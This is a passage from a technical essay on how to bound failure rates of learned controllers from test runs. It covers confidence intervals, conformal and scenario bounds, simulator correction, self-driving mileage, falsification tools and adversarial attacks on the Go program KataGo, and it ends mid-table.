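Accurate reports distinguish a failed search from a failed system. Kresse and colleagues state that a controller they cannot certify is not necessarily unsafe. The 2023 framework's procedure is not guaranteed to end, so the experimenters stopped it after 25 rounds, or 100 for certificates made of two functions, and counted any run that reached the limit as a failure of the procedure. Kranzlmüller and colleagues are equally careful when they write that the affine network could not verify Exponential within 10,000 epochs, but their explanation, that the network was not expressive enough, goes beyond what the runs could show.

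*Learning to Stabilize High-dimensional Unknown Systems Using Lyapunov-guided Exploration* (Zhang and Fan, 2023) presents a method that learns a model of the plant, a controller and a Lyapunov function together from sampled trajectories. Its largest test is a detailed model of an F-16 jet with 16 state variables, where the learned controllers pulled out of dives and reached waypoints better than those of the competing methods. Zhang and Fan say that the loss terms converged in all their case studies, but that "it is hard to guarantee that the loss always converges on any system". They add that fully validating the Lyapunov function would require formal verification.

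The paper claims without qualification, in its list of contributions, that the algorithm learns a stabilising controller. The theorem behind this claim assumes that the loss converges in every round, and in particular that $V$ meets its decrease condition by a fixed margin at every sampled state. No function can do this at samples close enough to the goal, because $V$ is already almost at its minimum there. Once the data include such samples, this loss stays above zero even for a stable loop.

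## What a number of successful runs shows about the failure rate

The evidence for a controller without a certificate is usually a number of successful rollouts. These can put an upper bound on its failure rate in conditions like those of the tests, but they cannot show that it never fails.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ on a run drawn at random from some distribution of starting states and disturbances. The probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

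$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, so for large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$. For 300 successful runs, the exact value is 0.99 per cent and the approximation gives 1 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If a controller's true failure rate is above 1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty series of 300 runs will have no failures. This does not mean that a controller that completes 300 runs without a failure has a 95 per cent chance of failing on less than 1 per cent of runs. For example, if 10,000 controllers each fail on 2 per cent of runs, about 23 of them will pass all 300 tests, and those 23 still have a failure rate of 2 per cent. Estimating the probability that a controller's failure rate is low also requires a judgement about which failure rates were plausible before the tests.

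### When some runs fail

With $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The sum is the probability of at most $k$ failures, and for $k = 0$ the equation reduces to the one above. Setting the probability of at least $k$ failures to 0.05 gives a lower bound. A two-sided 95% interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses 0.025 for each bound.

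| Runs | Upper bound, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1 to about 1.6 per cent. Reports should say whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2 per cent on the success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials. That is the two-sided limit, and the one-sided limit is 86.1 per cent.

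The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, does not work when every run succeeds, which is the case that matters most here. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval for the failure rate is 0 to 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by trial and error, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is valid for any number of runs.

These bounds shrink slowly. A common target for the most critical functions of an airliner is at most one failure in a billion hours. Treating each hour as an independent trial, a test would need

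$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 3 \times 10^9$$

failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 340 years, and a single failure along the way would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Directed searches and rare-event sampling can find failures sooner, but plain repetition cannot support a claim of this kind.

### What the calculation assumes

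The tests must draw starting states and disturbances from the distribution that the controller will meet in use. Suppose the controller fails on 5 per cent of runs that start from difficult states, and never on other runs. If difficult states make up 2 per cent of the tests, the failure rate in testing is 0.1 per cent, and 300 runs will probably all succeed. If difficult states make up 40 per cent of starting states in use, the controller will fail on 2 per cent of runs, twice the 1 per cent bound that the tests seemed to establish.

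The runs must also be independent. If the loop is deterministic and an engineer runs it ten times from each of 30 starting states, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent. *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode to avoid this. Independence is harder to achieve with physical robots because trials may share a setup, an operator or one continuous session, as *Physical AI* points out.

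The controller has to stay the same throughout the test. If it fails on run 200 and the engineer retrains it, the earlier runs tested a different controller, and the count starts again from zero. A controller that fails 1 per cent of the time will eventually produce 300 clean runs in a row, after about 1,940 runs on average. Someone who keeps testing until such a streak appears, and then reports only the streak, can therefore make almost any controller seem to meet a 1 per cent bound.

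Each run also has a fixed length, and the bound covers only failures within that length. If every run lasts 10 seconds, the data do not cover failures after 10 seconds. We can extrapolate to longer runs by assuming a constant failure rate, but drift, wear and slow instabilities violate that assumption. A state that grows by 0.01 per cent at each step is only 13 per cent larger after 1,250 steps, but it will eventually exceed any limit.

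Choosing the best of several controllers after the tests also invalidates the calculation. Training usually starts from random weights, determined by a number called the seed. Suppose an engineer trains 20 controllers from different seeds, each of which fails on 1 per cent of runs, and tests each one 300 times. The chance that at least one controller passes all its tests is 63 per cent. To get a valid bound, the engineer can either test the chosen controller on 300 new runs or divide the permitted 5 per cent error among the 20 candidates. Dividing the error gives an upper bound of 2 per cent on the failure rate of a controller that passed all 300 tests.

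### A controller with 9,675 successful runs

All these assumptions matter for *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, a study with an impressive record. Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control many different plants. The plants are linear, with next state $Ax + Bu$, and the aim is to minimise the sum of $x^{\top}Qx + u^{\top}Ru$ over time. If $A$ and $B$ are known, standard theory gives the optimal controller, $u = -Kx$, called the linear quadratic regulator.

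The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It receives the last 13 states and the weights in the cost function, but not $A$ or $B$. Bin Mohaya and colleagues trained it to imitate the optimal controllers of 15 systems, including a pendulum, a car suspension and several robot arms. They then briefly trained a separate copy on each of 13 other systems. In 9,675 simulated runs on the 28 systems, they observed no instability.

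Putting 9,675 into the formula gives an upper bound of 0.031 per cent, but the runs do not justify a bound that low. For each of the 15 original systems, the 450 runs cover every combination of ten versions of the plant, nine cost settings and five starting states. The other systems have only five versions each. If the version of the plant alone determines whether the loop is stable, all the runs that share a version count as one trial.

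| Systems | Runs per system | Bound if all runs are independent | Plant versions | Bound if only the version matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 original | 450 | 0.66% | 10 | 26% |
| 13 with their own copies | 225 | 1.3% | 5 | 45% |

The figures in the last column are probably too pessimistic, because the network's behaviour also depends on the cost setting and the state. But we can't tell from the number of runs alone where the right figure lies between the two columns.

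The figure of 0.031 per cent would also at best describe the average failure rate over the 28 systems, in the proportions in which the study tested them. A user has one system, controlled by one of 14 sets of weights, and its failure rate may differ from that average. The test versions differ from the nominal plant by at most 10 per cent in each parameter, the simulations have no noise, and the listed run length is 25 seconds (1,250 steps of 0.02 seconds). Bin Mohaya and colleagues call their results empirical, not certified, and name guarantees as the next step.

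### From validation runs to a performance bound

A September 2026 follow-up by the same team draws test conditions independently instead of taking them from a grid. It measures how much the network's control cost exceeds the optimal controller's, which is a harder test than whether the loop stays stable.

Bin Mohaya and colleagues use an exact identity from the theory of the linear quadratic regulator. The lowest possible cost from the start $x_0$ is $x_0^{\top}Px_0$, where the matrix $P$ comes from an equation in $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. Let $e_t = u_t + Kx_t$ be the difference between the network's action and the optimal one, and let $W = R + B^{\top}PB$. Then the cost of the first $\tau$ steps is

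$$x_0^{\top}Px_0 \;-\; x_\tau^{\top}Px_\tau \;+\; \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} e_t^{\top} W e_t.$$

The second term is never positive. The relative excess cost is therefore at most

$$X = \frac{\sum_t e_t^{\top} W e_t}{x_0^{\top}Px_0},$$

a single number for each run.

The halving loop is a simple check. For the plant $x + u$ with $Q = R = 1$, the equation gives $P = 1.618$ and $K = 0.618$, so the controller $u = -0.5x$ differs from the optimal one by $e = 0.118x$. With $W = 2.618$ and the states $x_0$, $x_0/2$, $x_0/4$ and so on, $X$ is 0.030. Adding up the cost directly gives $1.667x_0^2$, which is also 3 per cent more than the optimal $1.618x_0^2$.

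The certificate for each system takes three steps:

1. Run the loop 200 times, drawing a new plant, cost setting and starting state each time. Take the largest $X$ as the threshold.
2. Run it 1,000 more times with new draws, and count the runs in which $X$ exceeds the threshold.
3. Apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count.

The result is an upper bound, with 95 per cent confidence, on the fraction of runs whose cost exceeds the optimum by more than a given amount. The table shows five of the 28 systems.

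| System | Threshold for excess cost | Runs above it, of 1,000 | Bound on their frequency | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.0005% | 16 | 2.4% | 0.0005% |
| Simple pendulum | 2.0% | 2 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Fluid tank | 9.6% | 10 | 1.7% | 130% |
| Segway | 600% | 1 | 0.5% | 1,500% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,100% | 6 | 1.2% | 6,200% |

The abstract emphasises that every bound on the frequency of exceeding the threshold is below 3.1 per cent. The threshold is the worst result in 200 runs, so few later runs will exceed it even if the controller is poor. The threshold itself is a better measure of the controller's quality. It is below 10 per cent for 20 systems, but for the inverted pendulum the certificate allows a cost of 12 times the optimum.

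With 28 certificates at 95 per cent confidence each, one or two may well be wrong. Bin Mohaya and colleagues therefore also divide the 5 per cent chance of error by 28. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with 95 per cent confidence, and the largest is still below 3.8 per cent.

The three most difficult systems received extra training, and the Segway's starting region was half the usual size, but both decisions came before calibration. The Segway's certificate therefore covers only the smaller region.

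The certificates apply to linear, noise-free plants with fully measured states, physical parameters within 10 per cent of nominal, and one of nine cost settings. They cover 500 steps, after which the guarantee continues only if the optimal controller takes over, which requires knowing the plant. Computing $X$ also requires $A$ and $B$ for every test plant, and anyone who has them can compute the optimal controller directly. The certificate is useful for a network that will later control plants from the same family whose matrices nobody has measured.

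In a later extension, *Generalizable Output Feedback Optimal Control via Transformers Without Explicit State Estimation*, AL-Sunni, Bin Mohaya and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that receives only a short window of noisy measurements. Its median cost was 0.4 per cent above the optimum on systems from the training set and 1.0 per cent above it on other systems after brief further training. These medians do not show how often the cost was far higher.

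### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

The 200 calibration runs are enough for a guarantee without the other 1,000. If a new run comes from the same distribution, each of the 201 runs is equally likely to have the largest $X$, so the new run exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. Split conformal prediction is based on this argument. In general, a new run's score is at most the $k$th smallest of $n$ calibration scores with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. Choosing $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ makes this probability at least $1-\delta$, if $k \le n$.

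The score can be anything computed from a whole run, such as an aircraft's largest deviation from its planned path. With 200 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest deviation on the next flight will be no greater than the 191st smallest calibration score with probability at least 95 per cent. The states within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run counts as one observation.

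This probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over the new run. An unlucky set of 200 runs gives a threshold that later runs exceed much more often than 0.5 per cent of the time. In the data of Bin Mohaya and colleagues, an average of 0.6 per cent of validation runs exceeded their threshold across the 28 systems, close to the predicted 0.5, but the share for individual systems ranged from 0 to 2.1 per cent.

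Scenario bounds separate the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from the chance that a new run goes badly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2023) uses the simplest one. The probability that $N$ independent runs all fall outside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of possible runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. So with confidence $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new runs is worse than the worst one in the sample. For 200 runs and 95 per cent confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 per cent. The same formula applies to a record with no failures, where it bounds the failure rate instead of the rate of runs worse than any in the sample.

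The bound weakens if the engineer also uses the runs to tune the controller. For convex problems, a theorem of Campi and Garatti shows exactly how much. If the engineer chooses $d$ numbers so that the controller meets the requirement in all $N$ sampled scenarios, the bound on the fraction of new scenarios that violate the requirement is the same as for $d - 1$ failures in $N$ fresh tests. With 300 scenarios, the bound is 1 per cent for one tuned number, 1.6 per cent for two and about 5 per cent for ten. The theorem gives no useful bound for a neural network, because training one is not a convex problem and involves thousands of weights or more, so a trained network has to be tested on fresh runs.

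What counts as one sample also matters, because a guarantee about whole runs needs whole runs as its samples. Akella and colleagues study controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, and ask whether the problem still has a solution at the next step. They sample states uniformly and check one step from each. Success shows that the next step is feasible from most states, which they note is weaker than feasibility at every step. For example, if each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of failure, fewer than 1 in 100 runs of 500 steps would succeed.

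Even then, "with probability $1-\delta$" refers to a single, randomly drawn run. In a deterministic loop, the starting state determines whether the run fails, so the controller fails every time for a user who always starts from a bad state. The chance of at least one failure also grows with repeated use. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, it is 63 per cent over 100 independent runs.

### Comparing two controllers

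Engineers often need to know only which of two controllers is better, but this can take more runs than people expect. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 per cent takes about 356 independent trials per controller, with a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real one. Robotics papers typically use 20 to 40 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, cites an example with 20 trials per controller in which one controller succeeded 18 percentage points more often but still had a more than one in ten chance of being the worse of the two.

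Two controllers are easier to compare when both run on the same scenarios, because scenarios in which both succeed or both fail then drop out of the comparison. Suppose A succeeds in 180 of 200 scenarios and B in 170. If each ran on a separate set of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.13). Now suppose both ran on the same 200, and A alone succeeded in 12 and B alone in 2. If the controllers were equally good, each of these 14 scenarios would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of only 1.3 per cent.

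*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses pairing to test whether robot teams that exchange less information than a reference team still perform well enough. The study puts Clopper–Pearson bounds on the probability that only the candidate team succeeds and the probability that only the reference team does. It accepts a candidate if these bounds show that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference team's, and it uses fresh scenarios for this final check. If a small study finds "no significant difference" without stating a margin, it may have had too few runs to detect a difference.

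Stopping early saves trials, but an ordinary test becomes invalid if the engineer repeats it after every run and stops at the first significant result. A betting scheme avoids this. The engineer starts with 1 unit of money and, whenever exactly one controller succeeds, bets half the current amount on A. The amount is multiplied by 1.5 if A succeeded and halved if B did. If B is at least as good as A, the amount does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer may therefore check after every run and declare A better as soon as the amount reaches 20. Eight runs in which only A succeeds are enough if there are none in which only B succeeds, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$.

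More refined schemes adjust the stakes. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for 10 to 50 trials that needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than comparable methods. A test that stops early also needs a different kind of interval, because a Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however long the test runs.

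### Correcting a simulator with physical trials

Simulated runs are cheap, but they measure the simulator's failure rate. A million of them can give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues found a way to use a few physical trials to correct many simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), they run the robot on $n$ real scenarios, simulate the same $n$ scenarios, and simulate $N$ more. The simplest version of the estimate is

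$$\text{mean of the } N \text{ simulated scores} \;+\; \text{mean of (real} - \text{simulated) over the } n \text{ pairs}.$$

If the robot succeeds in 80 per cent of the additional simulations, and in the paired runs it succeeds 8 percentage points less often in reality than in simulation, its estimated real-world success rate is 72 per cent. The correction removes the simulator's bias, whatever its size, as long as the paired and additional scenarios come from the same distribution.

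This saves physical trials only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well enough. With many simulations, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between paired real and simulated scores. If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, each difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. This is lower than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, the estimate is worse than one from the physical trials alone.

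Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 paired trials in each experiment.

| Controller and starting positions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on one task | 0.72 | more than 25% |
| General-purpose network, four positions | 0.59 | more than 20% |
| The same network, three positions | −0.05 | none |

Dropping one of the four starting positions removed the benefit. That position was difficult both in reality and in the simulator, and it accounted for much of the correlation between the two. More simulation does not make up for a poor match. When the team resampled its scenarios up to 50,000 times, the intervals stopped shrinking by about 5,000 resamples.

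The guarantee also depends on an assumption that the experiments met only approximately. The physical trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used objects from a public library, filtered to resemble them. The method is also better suited to estimating average performance than safety. In the first experiment, adding the simulations narrowed the 90 per cent interval for the mean score from 0.187 to 0.16, which is still far too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

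### Miles driven

Road vehicles have the longest physical record of any learned controller, and what that record can prove depends on what counts as a failure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to fatal crashes. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

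That is the best case. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. But Kalra and Paddock noted that injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to assess the injury rate.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven enough miles to estimate the rates of the more frequent outcomes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Rates are crashes per million miles.

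| Outcome | Analysis | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two analyses give different rates because they define injury crashes differently and adjust differently for unreported crashes, but their relative reductions agree closely. The company's methods come from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

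The first row depends on judgement. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, which human drivers often leave unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and used all 64. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure, but it would compare Waymo incidents that include trivial contacts with human crashes reported to the police. The injury rates have a different weakness. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

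The record is still too short to compare death rates. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas would have had only about 1.1. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance a third of the time. Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test fatalities separately.

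The miles also come from many versions of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) argues that every update and every change in the environment potentially invalidates earlier experience. Waymo pools data across releases because splitting it would leave too little for each. A new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show from its own record that its serious-crash rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Pooled data can show that the company's cars have been safer than human drivers so far. Applying that result to next month's software requires confidence in how the company develops and checks each release, and mileage is only indirect evidence for that.

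Results from one place may not hold in another. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco and 3 per cent above in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, which are too few to confirm or contradict the other results.

### What a report of success should state

Many reports leave out the numbers that a reader needs to compute a bound. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, even RoboArena, a project that compares robot controllers across seven institutions in thousands of runs, gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per controller. A usable report states:

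- which version of the controller and plant the team tested, including the control rate and how many past readings the controller uses, since changing either changes the closed loop;
- when the team froze the controller, how many candidates it trained, and whether it chose the final one before seeing these tests;
- the distribution of starting states, plant parameters and disturbances, and how it relates to the intended use;
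- the number of independent draws, as well as the number of runs if several runs share a draw;
- the length of a run and the exact definition of failure;
- how the team decided when to stop testing;
- every failure and every excluded run, with reasons;
- the resulting bound, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and how many such bounds the report contains.

For the simple pendulum in the September 2026 study, the team froze the controller and then ran it 1,000 times for 500 steps, each time with an independently drawn pendulum, cost setting and starting state. The measure of excess cost passed the preset limit of 2 per cent in two runs. With one-sided 95 per cent confidence, it passes that limit in at most 0.6 per cent of runs drawn from the same distribution.

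## Searching for failures that ordinary tests miss

Random runs mostly repeat ordinary conditions, so they rarely reach a failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances. Falsification looks for such failures deliberately. A program simulates a run, scores how close the run came to violating the requirement, and uses the scores so far to choose the next run. A negative score means the run violated the requirement, so the search stops.

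### Scoring a run

Suppose a quantity $y$ must stay at or below a limit $c$ from time 0 to time $T$. The score, usually called the robustness, is the smallest margin during the run:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \big(c - y(t)\big) = c - \max_{0 \le t \le T} y(t).$$

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compute it for a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search chooses the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, spread over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. These two runs use no brake:

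| Throttle | Peak speed in the first 20 s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full at the first three moments, then zero | 119.6 | $+0.42$ |
| Full throughout | 120.2 | $-0.21$ |

The first run satisfies the rule, although the car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds end. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for a run in which the car never moves. That run scores 120, and the search can use the difference in scores to rank the first run as far closer to a violation.

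For compound requirements, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". Another rule for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The score is the larger of (peak revolutions − 3,000) and (35 − peak speed). If the engine peaks at 3,500 and the speed at 34, the score is 500, the larger of 500 and 1. A slightly higher speed leaves the score at 500, so the search gets no guidance about speed until it has lowered the revolutions.

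Rules about gears cause a different problem because a gear is a whole number. The score stays at a fixed value such as 0.5 over large sets of inputs, so it does not show which changes would help the search.

### Random and directed search

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools with random search. Each tool had ten attempts to find a violation of each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts succeeded when all tools had to use the same input format. Where all ten succeeded, the mean number of simulations is in brackets.

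| Requirement | Random | Bayesian optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays below 35 for 4 s if the engine turns slowly | 10 (157) | 10 (305) | 10 (34) | 10 (31) |
| Car stays in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (74) | 10 (68) | 10 (13) | 10 (14) |
| Last two of five cars regularly move apart | 0 | 1 | 8 | no result |
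| Neural controller settles a magnet at its target | 10 (277) | 10 (76) | no result | 10 (158) |
| Pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 | 10 (201) | no result | 10 (5) |

In the first row, random search ran 15,000 simulations without a violation. The zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the violation rate. This bound applies only to random pedal movements, and a driver who holds the accelerator down causes a violation every time.

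The language model was GPT-5, which received the requirement and the names of the signals. It found the violation in the first row on its first simulation in all ten attempts. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with and without this information. When it received only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. With the names and the requirement, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and always succeeded.

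Names help less when the weakness is inside a learned controller, because knowing what a throttle does does not help in guessing where a neural network goes wrong. On the magnet, in a version of the contest that allowed any input format, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found a violation in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Random search found a violation in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average.

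### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose the next test. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean score $m(w)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(w)$ for every untested condition $w$. The next test is at the condition with the smallest value of

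$$m(w) - \beta\,\sigma(w),$$

a pessimistic estimate of the score. Take $\beta = 2$ and two conditions. The first has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05, so its pessimistic estimate is 0.2. The second has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.4, which gives $-0.2$. The search tests the second, because the model knows so little about it that a violation is still plausible.

This method can also end with a guarantee. If the pessimistic estimate is above zero for every condition, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ no condition in the range violates the requirement. The theorem assumes that

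- each part of the score varies smoothly with the conditions, with a known limit on its roughness (formally, a bound on its norm in the function space that belongs to the model);
- any noise in the measured scores has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- $\beta$ is large enough, which depends on the roughness limit, on $\delta$ and on how much the tests have revealed.

The roughness limit has the same role as the Lipschitz bound in the grid check of a certificate, and tests cannot establish either one. Someone also has to find the true minimum of the pessimistic estimate over all conditions, but Ghosh and colleagues search for it with general-purpose optimisers, which may miss it.

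The smoothness assumption fails for many compound requirements, because taking the larger or smaller of two scores creates kinks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore model each part separately and combine the predictions afterwards. They tested this on the score

$$\max(\sin w,\ \cos w) + 0.65, \qquad 0 < w < 10,$$

which is negative only for $w$ between about 3.85 and 4.00, or 1.6 per cent of the range. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum after about 5 steps in all 15 trials. A single model of the whole score took more than 35 steps, and in 5 trials it never got there.

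A search that uses a bad model can find fewer violations than random sampling. This happened with a learned controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill, when the search used a single model and both methods ran 200 simulations. The search with separate models found far more violations than either. On a simulated robot arm, random sampling found no violations in three of ten experiments.

The ARCH-COMP results are also mixed. The Bayesian tool beat random search on the pacemaker but needed about twice as many simulations as random search for the car's rule about a slow engine. The pacemaker is the fairer comparison because it has only one requirement, whereas the tool tested all ten of the car's requirements at once under a single limit on simulations.

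### How likely is the failure?

Finding a violation does not show how often it will happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, probability estimation, and formal methods such as reachability analysis.

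Importance sampling estimates small probabilities by making failures more common in the tests and then correcting the estimate for that change. Suppose a run fails whenever a disturbance $x$, drawn from the standard normal distribution, exceeds 4. About 3.2 runs in 100,000 will fail. An engineer would need about 3.2 million ordinary runs to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value.

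Now draw $x$ from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, so that half the runs fail. Each failure counts with the weight

$$\frac{\text{real density of } x}{\text{density used in the test}} = e^{8 - 4x}.$$

A failure at $x = 4.5$ counts as $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, of a failure. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the true rate, and the same precision now takes about 450 runs.

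This works only if the engineer knows roughly where all the important failures are. If the run also fails when $x$ is below $-4$, the true failure rate is twice as high. A test centred on 4 will almost never draw such a value, so the estimate will settle at half the true rate, and its standard error will be small even though the estimate is wrong. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that fits a statistical model to predict where the system fails, refines it with further simulations, and uses it both to search for failures and to estimate their probability.

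### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation shows only that this method found none within its budget, among the inputs it could produce. The zero-failure formula does not apply to a directed search, because each test depends on the earlier ones.

A recurrent neural network controls the steam condenser in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. In 2025, the tool FReaK found a violation in all ten of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a simpler model to the system and computes which inputs would bring that model closest to a violation. It did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that attempted the benchmark that year found a violation, so someone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was fine.

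The shape of the inputs can matter as much as the search method. One rule requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The Bayesian tool never found a violation when it varied the pedals smoothly. When the pedals could jump from one position to another, it found a violation in each of its ten attempts, after 10 simulations on average.

Khandait and colleagues also report results from Part-X, a tool that estimates what share of all inputs violate a requirement, with 95 per cent confidence bounds. For the rule about second gear, with the fixed input format, both bounds were zero. But Part-X found violations in all ten attempts, and random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests a share of about 1.3 per cent. The bounds were also zero for a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, where Part-X found no violation but the Bayesian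 tool found one in every attempt. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these results in depth. One possible cause is that Part-X relies on Gaussian processes, which may fit a score with plateaus badly. A confidence bound calculated from a model of the score is reliable only if the model fits the score well.

A reported violation also needs checking. The organisers rerun each submitted input and could not confirm some violations reported by a tool that ignores what happens between its sampling times.

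### Superhuman programs with a weakness

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat it. This adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but could not see its weights. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo moved without looking ahead, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move.

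The adversary, which is not a strong player, lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. Games against ordinary opponents almost never contain such rings, so KataGo's excellent results did not reveal the weakness.

KataGo's developer then added examples of these positions to the training games. The original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against the retrained network when KataGo did not look ahead, and none of 400 when KataGo examined 600 positions per move. But further training of the adversary made the attack work again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

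| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
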